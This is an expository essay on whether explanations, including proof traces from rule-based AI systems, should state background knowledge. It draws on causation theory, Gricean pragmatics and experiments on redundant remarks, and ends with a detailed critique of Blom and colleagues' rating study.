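# When an explanation should state or omit what people already know

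## What counts as background knowledge in an explanation?

An explanation answers a question about why something happened, or why a person or a program reached some conclusion. Philosophers call the thing being explained the *explanandum*. A complete explanation would give every condition that helped bring it about and every step of reasoning that leads to it, but people leave out what they expect the listener to take for granted. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied what people leave out and whether including it makes an explanation worse.

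This question matters in practice for computer systems that reason by explicit rules. These systems can print a *proof trace*, the full record of the premises and steps behind a conclusion. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, which detects events like illegal fishing. They write that its traces may suit an engineer looking for faults, but that other users, such as intelligence operators, cannot easily interpret them.

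### Causes and background causes

If someone drops a lit match in a barn and the barn burns down, people asked for the cause will name the match. They will not name the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Oxygen is a *background cause* here, a condition that helped bring about what is being explained but that people usually take for granted. Psychologists mostly call this an "enabling condition".

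*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) discusses a similar case, in which experts trace a house fire to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire. It was not sufficient alone, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, and it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. This does not yet solve the puzzle, since the flammable material was an indispensable part of the same set.

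Mackie sorts causes from background conditions using the *causal field*, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. The effect occurs in only some of those cases, and the cause has to distinguish them from the rest, so a feature shared by every case in the field cannot be the cause. Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. If we ask why he has it now and not earlier, the field is his own life, and the radiation can be the cause. If we ask why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not, everyone in the field had the radiation, so the cause must be something else, perhaps a feature of his constitution.

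In Mackie's notation, saying that A caused P in a field F typically means that, given whatever holds throughout F, the condition "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P. X is the other conditions that A needed, and Y is all the other ways P could have come about. A and X were present on the occasion, and Y was not. The barn's oxygen belongs to F, so it is not a candidate for A. Mackie concedes that it is generally arbitrary whether a feature goes in the field or among the conditions, as long as it doesn't go in both at once.

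Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, sets out and criticises an account of causes by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They hold that a cause must be either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, one outside the "usual state or mode of operation" of the thing in question. Air in a barn is normal, but in a laboratory whose staff keep oxygen out, the presence of oxygen is abnormal and may well be the cause of a fire. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. A peasant may blame a famine in India on the drought, while a world food authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves.

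Lipton thinks abnormality is the wrong test, because many causes are normal, such as the sun warming a rock. He argues that if people do not mention the sun when asked about a warm rock, it is because they assume the asker already knows about it, and they would still agree that the sun is a cause.

Whether a factor is a cause may be a separate question from whether it is worth mentioning. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, tested this on 76 students. The students read about Joan, whose garden thrives while some of her neighbours' plants are brown and shrivelled. In the version half of them read, Joan's mother asks what causes the plants to grow so well, while in the other version a friendly alien who knows very little about plants asks. The students first answered as Joan, in their own words, and later sorted a list of factors into causes and mere conditions.

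| Factor | Students who mentioned it to the alien | Students who mentioned it to the mother | Students who called it a cause, alien version | Students who called it a cause, mother version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 66% | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| Fertiliser | 34% | 18% | 87% | 87% |
| Sunlight | 26% | 5% | 18% | 21% |

The students said more to the alien, as Paul Grice's maxims of conversation would predict (only the difference for fertiliser could be due to chance), but their view of the causes hardly changed. Every student agreed that plants need sunlight, yet even among those who mentioned it unprompted, only a third later called it a cause.

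Cheng and Novick explain the odd status of sunlight by the comparison that the question invites, between Joan's yard and her neighbours'. They call the cases in such a comparison the focal set. Within it, a factor is a cause if the effect is noticeably more likely with the factor than without it:

ΔP = P(effect, given the factor) − P(effect, given no factor)

Joan waters more than her neighbours do, so water gets a high value. The sun shines on every yard, so there are no cases without it to compare, and nobody can compute the difference it makes. A constant factor like sunlight is an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of cases, and irrelevant if it never does.

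A second experiment, with 78 students, tested this account against the one based on normality. In a story about corn, the fields differed only in how rich the soil was. In a story about dandelions, the parts of a yard differed only in how much sun they got. About 90% of the students called soil nutrients a cause in the corn story, and 7% did so in the dandelion story. For sunlight, the figures were 12% in the corn story and 93% in the dandelion story. These percentages exclude a minority who read the comparison differently. Cheng and Novick also varied whether the deciding factor was common or rare in the story, but this had no visible effect.

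In a follow-up about a couch that catches fire, half of the students who answered the alien explained something about fire, smoking or cigarettes, while none of those who answered the mother did. Yet fewer than one in ten mentioned oxygen, even to the alien, who knew nothing about fire. People seem to leave out constant conditions partly because they are constant, regardless of what the listener knows, so a speaker's omission is weak evidence that the listener doesn't need the information. No one in these experiments received an explanation and judged it, so the results don't show whether listeners mind being told what speakers usually leave out.

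In *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird (2019) object that many theories give "cause" and "enable" the same meaning, although people distinguish them every day. On either view, the explanation omits the oxygen.

### The contrast in a why-question

Mackie's field and the focal set both involve a comparison, and a why-question usually implies one too. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues illustrate this in *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation* with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A reporter asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton says, "Because that's where the money is," which explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers. In another version he says he loved doing it, which explains why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Garfinkel held that every why-question implies such a contrast.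 Lipton claims this only for many why-questions, and adds that the contrast is often unstated. For example, someone who asks a friend "why were you late?" wants to know why the friend was late rather than on time, not late rather than absent.

The contrast a question draws determines much of what counts as background. Lipton borrows an example from Hart and Honoré in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. If we ask why he is ill today rather than yesterday, the answer is the parsnips, because he had the ulcer on both days. If we ask why he is ill when other people are not, the answer is the ulcer, because other people eat parsnips too. Each factor answers one question and is background to the other, and neither has to be unusual.

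Designers can build a system that leaves out of its explanations what the options have in common. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes explanations for a navigation system that proposes course changes to avoid collisions. The human supervisor sees only the features that distinguish the proposed manoeuvre from the original route or from an alternative.

Such selection suits some purposes better than others. Honoré himself notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) that when people give recipes or make predictions, they emphasize the whole set of conditions. Someone who wants to light a fire, for example, needs to know that it requires oxygen.

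### Four kinds of background

An explanation that contrasts two cases can omit the causes they share. The contrast is less helpful in deciding whether to omit a difference the listener has already noticed, or a step of reasoning that isn't a cause. Writers tend to call all three "background", but it is useful to distinguish them.

Take an invented case. The owner of an apple orchard has a program that watches the weather, and one evening in April it warns her that frost is likely to damage the crop that night. Its reasoning draws on four kinds of material:

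- *Common-sense knowledge* is what one can expect nearly any adult to know: "Minus 3 degrees is colder than minus 2."
- *Domain knowledge* is what people trained in a field know and outsiders usually do not: "Open apple blossom starts to die at about minus 2 degrees."
- *Situational facts* concern the particular case, and neither common sense nor training supplies them: "The forecast low for tonight is minus 3 degrees", or "The trees are in full bloom."
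- *Inference rules* are general statements that link premises to a conclusion: "If the forecast low is below the temperature at which the blossom starts to die, frost damage is likely."

The owner is a *domain expert*, a person trained in the field that the explanation is about, though she may know nothing about AI. She has known for decades when blossom dies. Her nephew, visiting from the city, is a *lay user*, a person without that training, so the sentence is news to him. Even the first sentence on the list is news to a child who hasn't learned about negative numbers. The owner can't know tonight's low from her experience with apples, so if she hasn't looked up the forecast, she needs it as much as her nephew does.

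Inference rules don't fit neatly in this list, because they are defined by their role in the argument rather than by who knows them. Anyone can supply the rule that things left out in the rain get wet, but other rules are known mainly to people in a particular trade. A designer who deletes all the rules from an explanation may therefore delete some that the reader can't fill in.

Blom and colleagues instead sort their material by its source: what a user told the system, what the system already held about the domain, the inference rules, and what the system inferred from the rest. They call the second class "background knowledge". It includes, for instance, the locations of ports and the boundaries of the sea zones in which a state has special economic rights. They have no separate class for common sense. Information counts as background knowledge if the system held it beforehand, whether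 or not a particular person also knew it.

Information may not count as background knowledge even if everyone in a conversation knows it. Stalnaker (2002) uses *common ground* for the background information that participants in a conversation presume they share. He traces the term to Grice's lectures. Bart Geurts gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, it would be common ground between them.

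The same thing can happen in the orchard. The owner saw the blossom on her trees this morning, so the sentence about the bloom is *redundant information* for her, meaning information that the listener already has or would infer unaided. But she may not know whether the program has that information. If the explanation includes the sentence, she learns that the program took the bloom into account, even though she learns nothing new about her trees.

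### Ratings and tests of understanding

Most studies that compare longer and shorter explanations need a measure of which is better. A *satisfaction rating* is a person's score for how clear, complete, satisfying or trustworthy they find an explanation. A test of understanding checks what the person can work out from the explanation, for example by asking what the system would do in a new case.

People may rate an explanation more highly when it includes irrelevant information. Bechlivanidis and colleagues describe work by Weisberg and others on explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", people's habit of assuming that others know what they know. Some readers got an explanation with an irrelevant remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe. Untrained adults and neuroscience students rated explanations with such remarks more highly, but experts did not. We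 can't tell from the ratings alone whether the remarks affected how well readers understood the finding.

A person's statement that an explanation helped is also a rating. In the ship study, participants' answers suggested that comparing manoeuvres, with explanations provided, had helped them understand the system's reasoning, and that supervising had become more work. Such answers are useful for assessing a tool, but a supervisor can feel well informed and still wrongly predict the ship's next move. Blom and colleagues also measured satisfaction.

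If the orchard program tells the nephew only that the trees are in bloom and that tonight's low will be minus 3, he may find the explanation clear and complete and give it top marks. But if asked whether the program would also have warned of damage at minus 1, he will probably wrongly say yes, since water freezes at zero and nobody has told him about the minus 2 threshold. His aunt, given every step, might take marks off for stating that minus 3 is colder than minus 2, but she would still get the question right.

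## Why might stating the obvious make an explanation worse?

The orchard owner loses only a second by reading that minus 3 is colder than minus 2, so it is not clear why she should think less of the explanation. One possible answer comes from the study of conversation. Listeners assume that speakers have a reason for what they say, and when a remark contains nothing new, they may look for that reason.

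### Grice's maxim of quantity

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the talk requires at that point. He divides this expectation into maxims. Speakers should say what they believe to be true and have evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear and brief. Under the maxim of quantity, they should also be as informative as the exchange requires, but not "more informative than is required." Grice compares this to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, they expect you to hand them four, not two or six.

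Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In Grice's example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and the other person replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Nearly everyone who works in a bank has never been to prison, so the listener assumes the speaker had a reason to mention it, and may conclude that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice calls a meaning conveyed this way an *implicature*.

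Even so, Grice calls the second half of the maxim "disputable", because one could argue that surplus information is "merely a waste of time" rather than a real fault. He replies that it can confuse people by raising side issues, and can mislead them if they think the speaker had some particular point in including it.

He also suspects that the rule is unnecessary, because the maxim of relevance would have the same effect. In an explanation, however, the two rules can give different results. The fact that minus 3 is colder than minus 2 is relevant to the frost warning, since the conclusion does not follow without it. The maxim of relevance therefore allows the sentence, and only a rule about quantity would remove it.

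### Hilton's conversational model

*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) argues that a good explanation of why something happened follows Grice's maxims. It distinguishes working out what most probably happened from choosing the part that answers the listener's question. An explainer can do the first perfectly and still give a poor explanation by citing a true cause that the listener already knew.

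Hilton's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after launch in 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of the booster rockets, and one of the seals burned through. Hearing about the seals is more informative for someone who already knows that the cold played a part. But someone who knows nothing about rockets won't see what the weather has to do with an explosion until they learn that the rocket had rubber seals and that rubber loses its flexibility in the cold. So Hilton's model favours whatever fills the gap in a particular listener's knowledge, whether the explanation is short or long.

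The model assumes that listeners can supply the rest themselves, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed that people explain an event by comparing it with the normal case and picking out what was abnormal. In one of their experiments, participants read that Sally buys something at a supermarket, that almost everyone else buys something there, that she does so at almost every other supermarket, and that she almost always has in the past. Asked for the cause, they answered that there was nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion. A story about Ralph, who trips over Linda while dancing, had the same pattern of facts, but participants blamed both Ralph and Linda. Hilton interprets this as participants relying on knowledge the stories left out, that most shoppers buy things and most dancers don't keep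 tripping.

Hilton also reports experiments showing that people can rate an explanation as worse without thinking it less true. In one case, a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. Participants who learned that the factory tests all its watches this way judged "because the hammer hit it" to be less informative, less relevant and less good as an explanation, but no less true. In a similar case, a factory worker has lung cancer. Participants who learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family also thought it less true that working in the factory had caused the cancer.

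The hammer experiment only partly supports leaving out the obvious, because the hammer was the whole explanation. Once people know that every watch gets hit, they want to know what was wrong with this one. The explanation omits this, so it is a case of saying too little. The result doesn't show how people would have rated "the glass was faulty and the hammer hit it", which answers the question and adds something they already know.

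Another result in Hilton's review suggests that such additions can be welcome. When participants considered why John stopped to eat at a restaurant, they found "John was hungry" more informative and relevant than "John had money in his pocket", as expected, since people tend to take having money for granted. But they rated the statement about money as more informative and relevant if they already knew that John was hungry than if they did not. Once people know the main reason, it may make sense for them to check that the background conditions held too.

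Further evidence for the conversational view is that speakers fit their explanations to what the enquirer knows. In the experiments in *Attribution in conversational context*, people who closely monitor how they come across to others were no more likely than anyone else to make this adjustment, and if anything were less likely to, so the results do not support the idea that it is a social skill.

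### What readers infer from a redundant remark

People often say more than they need to, such as asking for "the red cup" when only one cup is in sight. Listeners generally tolerate this, and the extra word can even help them find the cup faster. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, review this work and note that it mostly concerns single adjectives. They wanted to know what happens when a speaker uses a whole sentence to state something that everyone would have assumed.

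In one story, John often goes to the grocery store around the corner. He comes home with groceries and tells his roommate Susan about the trip. Susan then tells another roommate, Peter, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Participants estimated how often John usually pays when he goes shopping, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always").

Shoppers nearly always pay, so Susan's remark that John paid is redundant. But a reader who assumes she had a reason for making it can infer that John doesn't usually pay. Kravtchenko and Demberg call this an *atypicality inference*. The reader takes Susan's words literally and makes sense of them by giving up the belief that John usually pays.

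Each of the three experiments had 700 English-speaking adults in the United States, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The experiments differed only in whether Susan made the remark with an exclamation mark, with "Oh yeah, and" in front of it, or as a plain sentence ending in a full stop. Each participant read six stories from a set of 24, plus four fillers. Two of the six stopped before the conversation, which gave a baseline. Different people gave the baseline and the later rating for any one story, so nobody was revising their own earlier answer.

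The researchers also tested remarks about optional steps, such as "He got some apples!" Not everyone who goes shopping gets apples, so this remark is informative. The table uses John's shopping trip as the example, but the ratings are averages across all the stories.

| How Susan made the remark | How often John pays, no remark | How often John pays, with remark | How often John gets apples, no remark | How often John gets apples, with remark |
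|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 85.8 | 72.4 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| "Oh yeah, and" | 84.7 | 73.8 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| Full stop | 85.6 | 80.3 | 41.1 | 46.5 |

The remark about paying lowered the ratings by 13.4 points when it ended with an exclamation mark, 10.9 when it began with "Oh yeah, and", and 5.3 when it ended with a full stop. All three drops were statistically reliable. The two emphatic versions did not differ reliably, but the plain version had a clearly weaker effect than either.

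The exclamation mark does not seem to have lowered the ratings by itself, even though it can signal surprise, because it did not lower them for the apples. In another version of the story, participants first read that John is typically broke and doesn't usually pay. Susan's remark was then news, and it hardly changed the ratings, which went from 48 to 45.7 with the exclamation mark and to 47.5 with "Oh yeah, and".

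The effect is moderate. Even at 72, the average reader still thought that John usually pays. The drops were larger for steps that people considered more routine, so there was no sharp line between obvious remarks and remarks worth making.

### Why the effect needs emphasis

Readers can also take a plain redundant sentence as a stray thought or the start of something more interesting, as in "He paid the cashier. Then he noticed it was his classmate." Emphasis makes these interpretations less likely because it signals that Susan meant to say this and that it was worth saying. Kravtchenko and Demberg add that some readers may notice the redundancy and simply decide that Susan is an odd speaker. Their scale would not have detected this, since its questions were only about John.

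They also tried to explain the difference mathematically. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*, start from a standard model in which the listener reasons about why the speaker chose these words:

P(s, h | u) ∝ P(u | s, h) × P(s | h) × P(h)

Here *u* is what Susan says, *s* is whether John paid this time, and *h* is how often he pays. The left side is what the listener believes after hearing her. It is proportional to the product of three probabilities: how likely Susan is to say *u* given *s* and *h*, how likely *s* is given *h*, and how likely the listener thought *h* was beforehand.

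In this model, Susan weighs how much her words tell the listener against the effort of saying them. If John nearly always pays, Peter will assume that he paid this time, so Susan doesn't need to say so. If John often doesn't pay, Peter would be unsure if she said nothing, so telling him that John paid is worth the effort. She is therefore more likely to mention it when John is an unreliable payer, and a listener who understands this lowers his estimate of *h*.

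That explains the inference, but it predicts almost no difference between the plain remark and the emphatic one. An exclamation mark takes extra effort and adds no information about whether John paid, so in this model Susan has no more reason to use one when John is unreliable than when he always pays.

Kravtchenko and Demberg solve this by allowing for listeners who miss or forget things. In the revised model, a listener has a 1% chance of missing or forgetting a plain remark, but only a 0.01% chance if the remark is emphatic. If John always pays, Peter would assume that he paid even without hearing Susan's remark, so she has little reason to emphasize it. She has more reason to do so if John often doesn't pay, because Peter would get the wrong idea if he missed the remark. Peter can therefore take her emphasis as evidence that John often doesn't pay.

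They chose the percentages by intuition but report that the exact values barely affect the results. The model shows that inattention could produce the pattern in the data, but not that participants actually overlooked the plain remark. However, earlier memory research did find that people often can't recall whether a story mentioned a routine step.

### Who draws the inference, and whether it takes effort

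*What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* (Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg, 2023) asked participants to explain their ratings, because a low rating is only indirect evidence of what someone was thinking. Most low ratings did reflect the inference. Occasionally, participants seemed to consider the inference, reject it and give a high rating, so the scale probably misses a few people who thought of it. Participants also took several tests of individual differences, and those with better reasoning abilities were more likely to draw the inference.

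This might suggest that the inference takes mental effort, apart from the effort of reading extra text. *Processing particularized pragmatic inferences under load* (Ryzhova and Demberg, 2020) tested this with 382 people, who listened to recorded stories. In one, a man at a swimming pool says that Lisa is there to swim too, and adds, "She brought her swimsuit!" During half of the stories, participants also had to follow a moving dot with the mouse. If the inference takes effort, following the dot should weaken it.

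Across all participants, the redundant remark lowered ratings by about 6 points, and following the dot made no reliable difference to that drop. The researchers then divided the participants by whether they had answered every comprehension question correctly. Among the 197 who had made at least one mistake, the remark lowered ratings by 10.9 points without the dot and 5.5 points with it. Among the other 185, the dot had no detectable effect.

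Ryzhova and Demberg conclude that the inference takes effort. The evidence is weak, because they decided on the two groups only after seeing the data, and the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. Participants also did not become less accurate at following the dot after the redundant remark, though they may have drawn the inference only later, when they reached the question about Lisa.

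### From stories to explanations

If people treat explanations as they treat Susan's remark, stating a truism could mislead them as well as waste their time. Suppose an investigator reports, "The barn burned down because someone dropped a match and there was oxygen in the air." A reader might wonder whether the oxygen had been in question, and conclude that the barn was unusual, like the laboratory whose staff keep oxygen out. The reader would then believe something false, even though the report was accurate.

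This can only happen if the truism could have been false. Kravtchenko and Demberg therefore chose stories about activities like shopping, which is possible without paying, and avoided ones like tennis, which arguably can't be played without a racket. Much of the common-sense knowledge in a computer's reasoning, like the need for a racket, could hardly be false. When the program's explanation includes the sentence "Minus 3 is colder than minus 2", the orchard owner can't conclude that it usually isn't. If she wonders why the sentence is there, she is more likely to decide that it was written for someone who doesn't know how negative numbers work. She may find that patronising, or trust the program less because its explanation seems poorly matched to what she knows.

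That second prediction is plausible, but the experiments on redundant remarks did not test it. They measured what participants believed about John or Lisa, not what they thought of the speaker. The participants were also reading or overhearing a conversation between fictional characters, so they had no reason to feel talked down to.

Both predictions also require that the listener already has the knowledge. Ryzhova and Demberg (2023) stress that atypicality inferences depend on familiarity with common sequences of events. Ryzhova (2026), in *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*, gives the example of a story about a restaurant visit that mentions that someone ate there. A reader who had never heard of restaurants would find this informative and would not find it odd. Similarly, mentioning the temperature at which blossom dies might seem strange to the orchard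 owner but not to her nephew.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect in explanations than in stories. Susan's remark about the cashier serves no purpose in the conversation unless it is news, whereas a known premise in an explanation is there to support the conclusion. A proof trace also presents every step in the same way, so it is closer to the version with the full stop, where the ratings dropped by only about 5 points. And a reader who knows that the program prints everything it used need not look for a special reason behind any one line. The reaction might be stronger if the program set a truism in bold type or opened with it. All of these predictions are extrapolated from short stories.

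*Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, comes closer to testing the idea, because its participants had to interpret explanations. It begins with a student who says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" She also needed to pass physiology, and she knew little about one of the two subjects. Most people would guess that she knew little about anatomy.

In the first experiment, some of the 154 participants learned about two balls that each had to get past a barrier to hit a third ball and send it through a gate. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. In one version, both balls had to hit the third ball, and in the other, one hit was enough. Other participants got a similar puzzle about two office workers who set off a motion detector, where one of the workers had been told to stay away.

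Participants then learned that a man called Ben had watched both balls get through and explained the result by naming one of them. They guessed whether he had named the likely ball or the unlikely one. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that he had named the unlikely one, their average answer across both puzzles was 84.6 when both causes were necessary and 41.4 when either would have been enough. Participants followed the same pattern when they had to choose an explanation themselves, with 89% naming the unlikely cause when both were necessary but only 32% when one was enough.

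So people infer what was normal from the cause that an explanation mentions. A barn fire needs both a match and oxygen, and these results suggest that if Ben had said the barn burned because of the oxygen, listeners would think the oxygen was the unusual part. But Ben always named only one cause. An explanation that names the match and then adds the oxygen might not have the same effect, since the listener already has an unusual event to account for the fire. The participants also did not say how good they thought Ben's explanation was.

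Blom and colleagues asked people to rate explanations with and without background knowledge. But a low rating alone would not show whether readers had drawn a wrong conclusion from the extra sentences or had just found them tedious.

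## What happened when people rated explanations with and without background knowledge?

Blom and colleagues built software that shortens proof traces in stages, then asked people to rate shorter and longer versions of the same explanations. In their table of ratings, adding truisms made little difference to the scores, while adding facts about the case, which the software also treated as background knowledge, clearly raised them. The table does not support their conclusion that people gave lower ratings to explanations that contained common-sense knowledge.

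### How the software shortens a proof

The traces came from a program called Consensus, which uses the tracking signals that ships broadcast and reports that people type in a restricted form of English. When someone asks who was fishing illegally, Consensus turns the question into logical formulas and searches for an answer using everything it has stored. If it concludes that a ship called the Sea Witch was fishing illegally, it can print each step that led to that conclusion.

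The explanation software turns this record into a graph of connected statements. Arrows lead from what users told Consensus and from its background knowledge, often through inference rules, to what it inferred and finally to the conclusion. The software can then apply up to three simplifying rules:

- *Flatten Logic* removes statements that only repeat or combine earlier ones.
- *Flatten Rules* removes inference rules. If premises P₁ to Pₙ lead to a conclusion C through an inference rule R, it replaces "P₁, …, Pₙ → R → C" with "P₁, …, Pₙ → C". This assumes that readers can work out the connection for themselves.
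- *Filter Knowledge* removes background knowledge and other material that counts as less relevant, and joins up what came before and after it.

An explanation of why a blizzard is likely in Alaska illustrates Flatten Logic and Flatten Rules. The weather service has forecast cold ground, high humidity, high winds and heavy snow. The full version states each forecast, then repeats it after the word "consequently". It then combines the wind and the snow, adds the humidity, and finally adds the cold ground, printing the growing list at each step. Flatten Logic reduces all this to one sentence listing the four forecasts, followed by the conclusion and a footnote saying that these four conditions make a blizzard likely. Flatten Rules then deletes the footnote.

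Blom and colleagues adapted all three from older methods of simplifying proofs. The software always applies Flatten Logic first, because the material it removes is the least likely to explain anything. It can then apply either or both of the others. Any combination is meant to leave enough for a reader to reach the conclusion.

### How the study worked

The researchers wrote 18 scenarios, 11 about illegal activity at sea and 7 about weather and natural hazards. They recruited 123 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 12 who gave nonsensical answers or took too little or too much time, which left 111.

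Participants played an analyst using the system to make a critical decision. Each page showed them a prediction with two explanations side by side, the simpler one first. (In a separate check with 35 people, the order did not affect which explanation they preferred.) Participants rated both explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they understood why the system had made the prediction and whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. Then they said whether the second explanation contained helpful information that the first lacked, and why. Each person had 30 minutes for six pages.

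The study made nine comparisons between versions, using two pages for each. About 35 to 40 people rated each comparison. The published averages combine the ratings for both pages.

| What the more complex version added | Satisfying: simpler | Satisfying: more complex | Complete: simpler | Complete: more complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5.57 | 5.14 | 5.35 | 5.89 |
| Background knowledge (both versions had inference rules) | 5.77 | 5.71 | 5.80 | 6.09 |
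| Background knowledge (neither version had inference rules) | 5.05 | 5.83 | 4.78 | 5.75 |
| Inference rules (both versions had background knowledge) | 5.09 | 5.74 | 5.12 | 5.94 |
| Inference rules (neither version had background knowledge) | 4.90 | 6.23 | 4.51 | 6.15 |
| Inference rules and background knowledge | 4.95 | 6.24 | 4.90 | 6.39 |
| Repetition and background knowledge | 4.94 | 5.82 | 4.70 | 6.39 |
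| Repetition and inference rules | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.59 | 5.92 |
| Inference rules in place of background knowledge | 5.00 | 5.82 | 4.90 | 5.69 |

Five statements and nine comparisons give 45 pairs of averages. The more complex version scored higher in 42. The three exceptions were satisfaction and trust in the comparison that added only repetition, and satisfaction in one of the comparisons that added background knowledge.

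### Did common-sense knowledge lower the ratings?

Two comparisons tested the effect of background knowledge by itself, with very different results. One used a page predicting a heatwave in Melbourne and a page locating a woman called Paula Lands in the Celtic Sea. The other used a page about an imminent volcanic eruption and a page about thunderstorm asthma, an outbreak of asthma attacks that a storm can set off when pollen levels are high.

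In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra material had no effect.

| Statement | Heatwave and Paula Lands, without background | With background | *p* | Asthma and volcano, without background | With background | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand why | 6.00 | 6.23 | .071 | 5.58 | 6.08 | < .001 |
| Sufficient detail | 5.91 | 6.26 | .052 | 5.18 | 5.98 | < .001 |
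| Satisfying | 5.77 | 5.71 | .513 | 5.05 | 5.83 | < .001 |
| Complete | 5.80 | 6.09 | .071 | 4.78 | 5.75 | < .001 |
| Trustworthy | 5.83 | 5.94 | .166 | 5.70 | 6.10 | .002 |

The heatwave and Paula Lands pages added common-sense knowledge. Average satisfaction fell very slightly, from 5.77 to 5.71, while the other four averages rose slightly. The averages are consistent with a group of 35 people, so the drop in satisfaction amounts to two points in total across the group.

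The researchers compared the ratings with the Friedman test, which considers which version each person rated higher but ignores by how much. For two versions, its formula reduces to:

χ² = (h − l)² / (h + l)

Here *h* is the number of people who rated the more complex version higher, and *l* is the number who rated it lower. Neither number includes people who gave both versions the same score. Since *h* and *l* must be whole numbers, one can work them out from the published χ².

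In the asthma and volcano comparison, χ² for the completeness ratings was 24, which is only possible if 24 people rated the version with background knowledge higher and nobody rated it lower. Nobody rated it lower for understanding, detail or satisfaction either, and only one person rated it lower for trust.

The truisms divided people more. On satisfaction, χ² was 0.43, which means 21 people scored the two versions differently and split 12 to 9, though it isn't clear from the statistic which version the 12 rated higher. On completeness, 11 people probably rated the version with the truisms higher, and 4 the version without. Some people may therefore have marked an explanation down for stating the obvious, even though the group as a whole did not. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect, such as an average drop of a quarter of a point in satisfaction.

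Blom and colleagues don't apply their threshold for statistical significance consistently. They set it at 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. By that standard, the truisms improved the ratings for understanding, detail and completeness, but the researchers report no significant difference for this comparison. They seem to have used 0.05 instead, since they also dismiss a *p* of 0.083 elsewhere. But they report that repetition made no significant difference, although *p* was 0.018 for both detail and completeness, which is significant even at 0.05.

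The small gains from truisms are still unconvincing. If the extra material had no effect, 45 tests with a threshold of 0.1 would produce four or five apparent differences by chance, on average. The safest reading is that the truisms had no clear effect on the average rating.

Blom and colleagues' ratings show no reliable penalty for stating relevant common-sense knowledge. This also weakens the question they raise of why their participants objected to such knowledge when those of Bechlivanidis and colleagues did not penalise irrelevant details. They suggest, perhaps correctly, that people may react differently to a statement that plays a part in reaching the conclusion.

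### What the software counted as background

Filter Knowledge removed very different things from different pages, as the full set of explanations in the appendix shows. On the heatwave page, the forecast was for more than 35 degrees, while the average maximum was 25 degrees over the previous month and 24 for a typical December. The longer version added only the sentence "35 degrees Celsius is greater than 24 and 25 degrees Celsius."

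The longer explanation about Paula Lands stated that she was female and alive, that the Celtic Sea is a surface and therefore not alive, and that her coordinates fell inside the polygon representing the sea. Two more footnotes gave the rules behind these steps. A reader who knows that she was on a yacht doesn't need all this, though the system may have needed it to distinguish people from places.

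Unlike the comparison of temperatures, the remark that Paula Lands is alive could mislead readers, who might wonder whether this had been in doubt. The study didn't measure what people inferred about her, and because the ratings were pooled, we can't tell whether her page was rated lower than the heatwave page.

On the asthma page, by contrast, the longer version added that the weather bureau had forecast high humidity that day. The argument needs this situational fact because, according to a rule given on another page in the study, the risk is high when a thunderstorm with lightning coincides with high pollen and high humidity. The shorter version mentioned the storm and the pollen but not the humidity, so the conclusion didn't follow from the rule. One participant wrote that the humidity made it clear why the storm could cause an asthma attack.

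The shorter volcano explanation listed increasingly frequent earthquakes, intruding magma and increased steaming. The longer version added the evidence for the magma and the steam. Local authorities had seen the ground swell and crack, and had reported grey steam. These observations are also situational facts.

It is hard to see what principle Filter Knowledge followed. Blom and colleagues say that background knowledge usually describes context or general knowledge, rather than something an entity in the scenario did. The humidity would fit that description, but so would the pollen and lightning, which stayed in. On a page predicting fog, the software kept the forecast of moist air and light winds but removed the forecast of clear skies, although the rule for fog requires all three. In an explanation of a ship's suspicious meeting at sea, it removed the tracking data showing that both ships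 had been stationary for over three hours.

One comparison tested adding facts that readers mostly already knew, while the other tested restoring evidence they had no way of knowing. This is probably the main reason the results differ. Another possible reason is that both versions of the heatwave and Paula Lands explanations included inference rules, while neither version of the asthma and volcano explanations did. Background facts might matter less once a reader has the rules.

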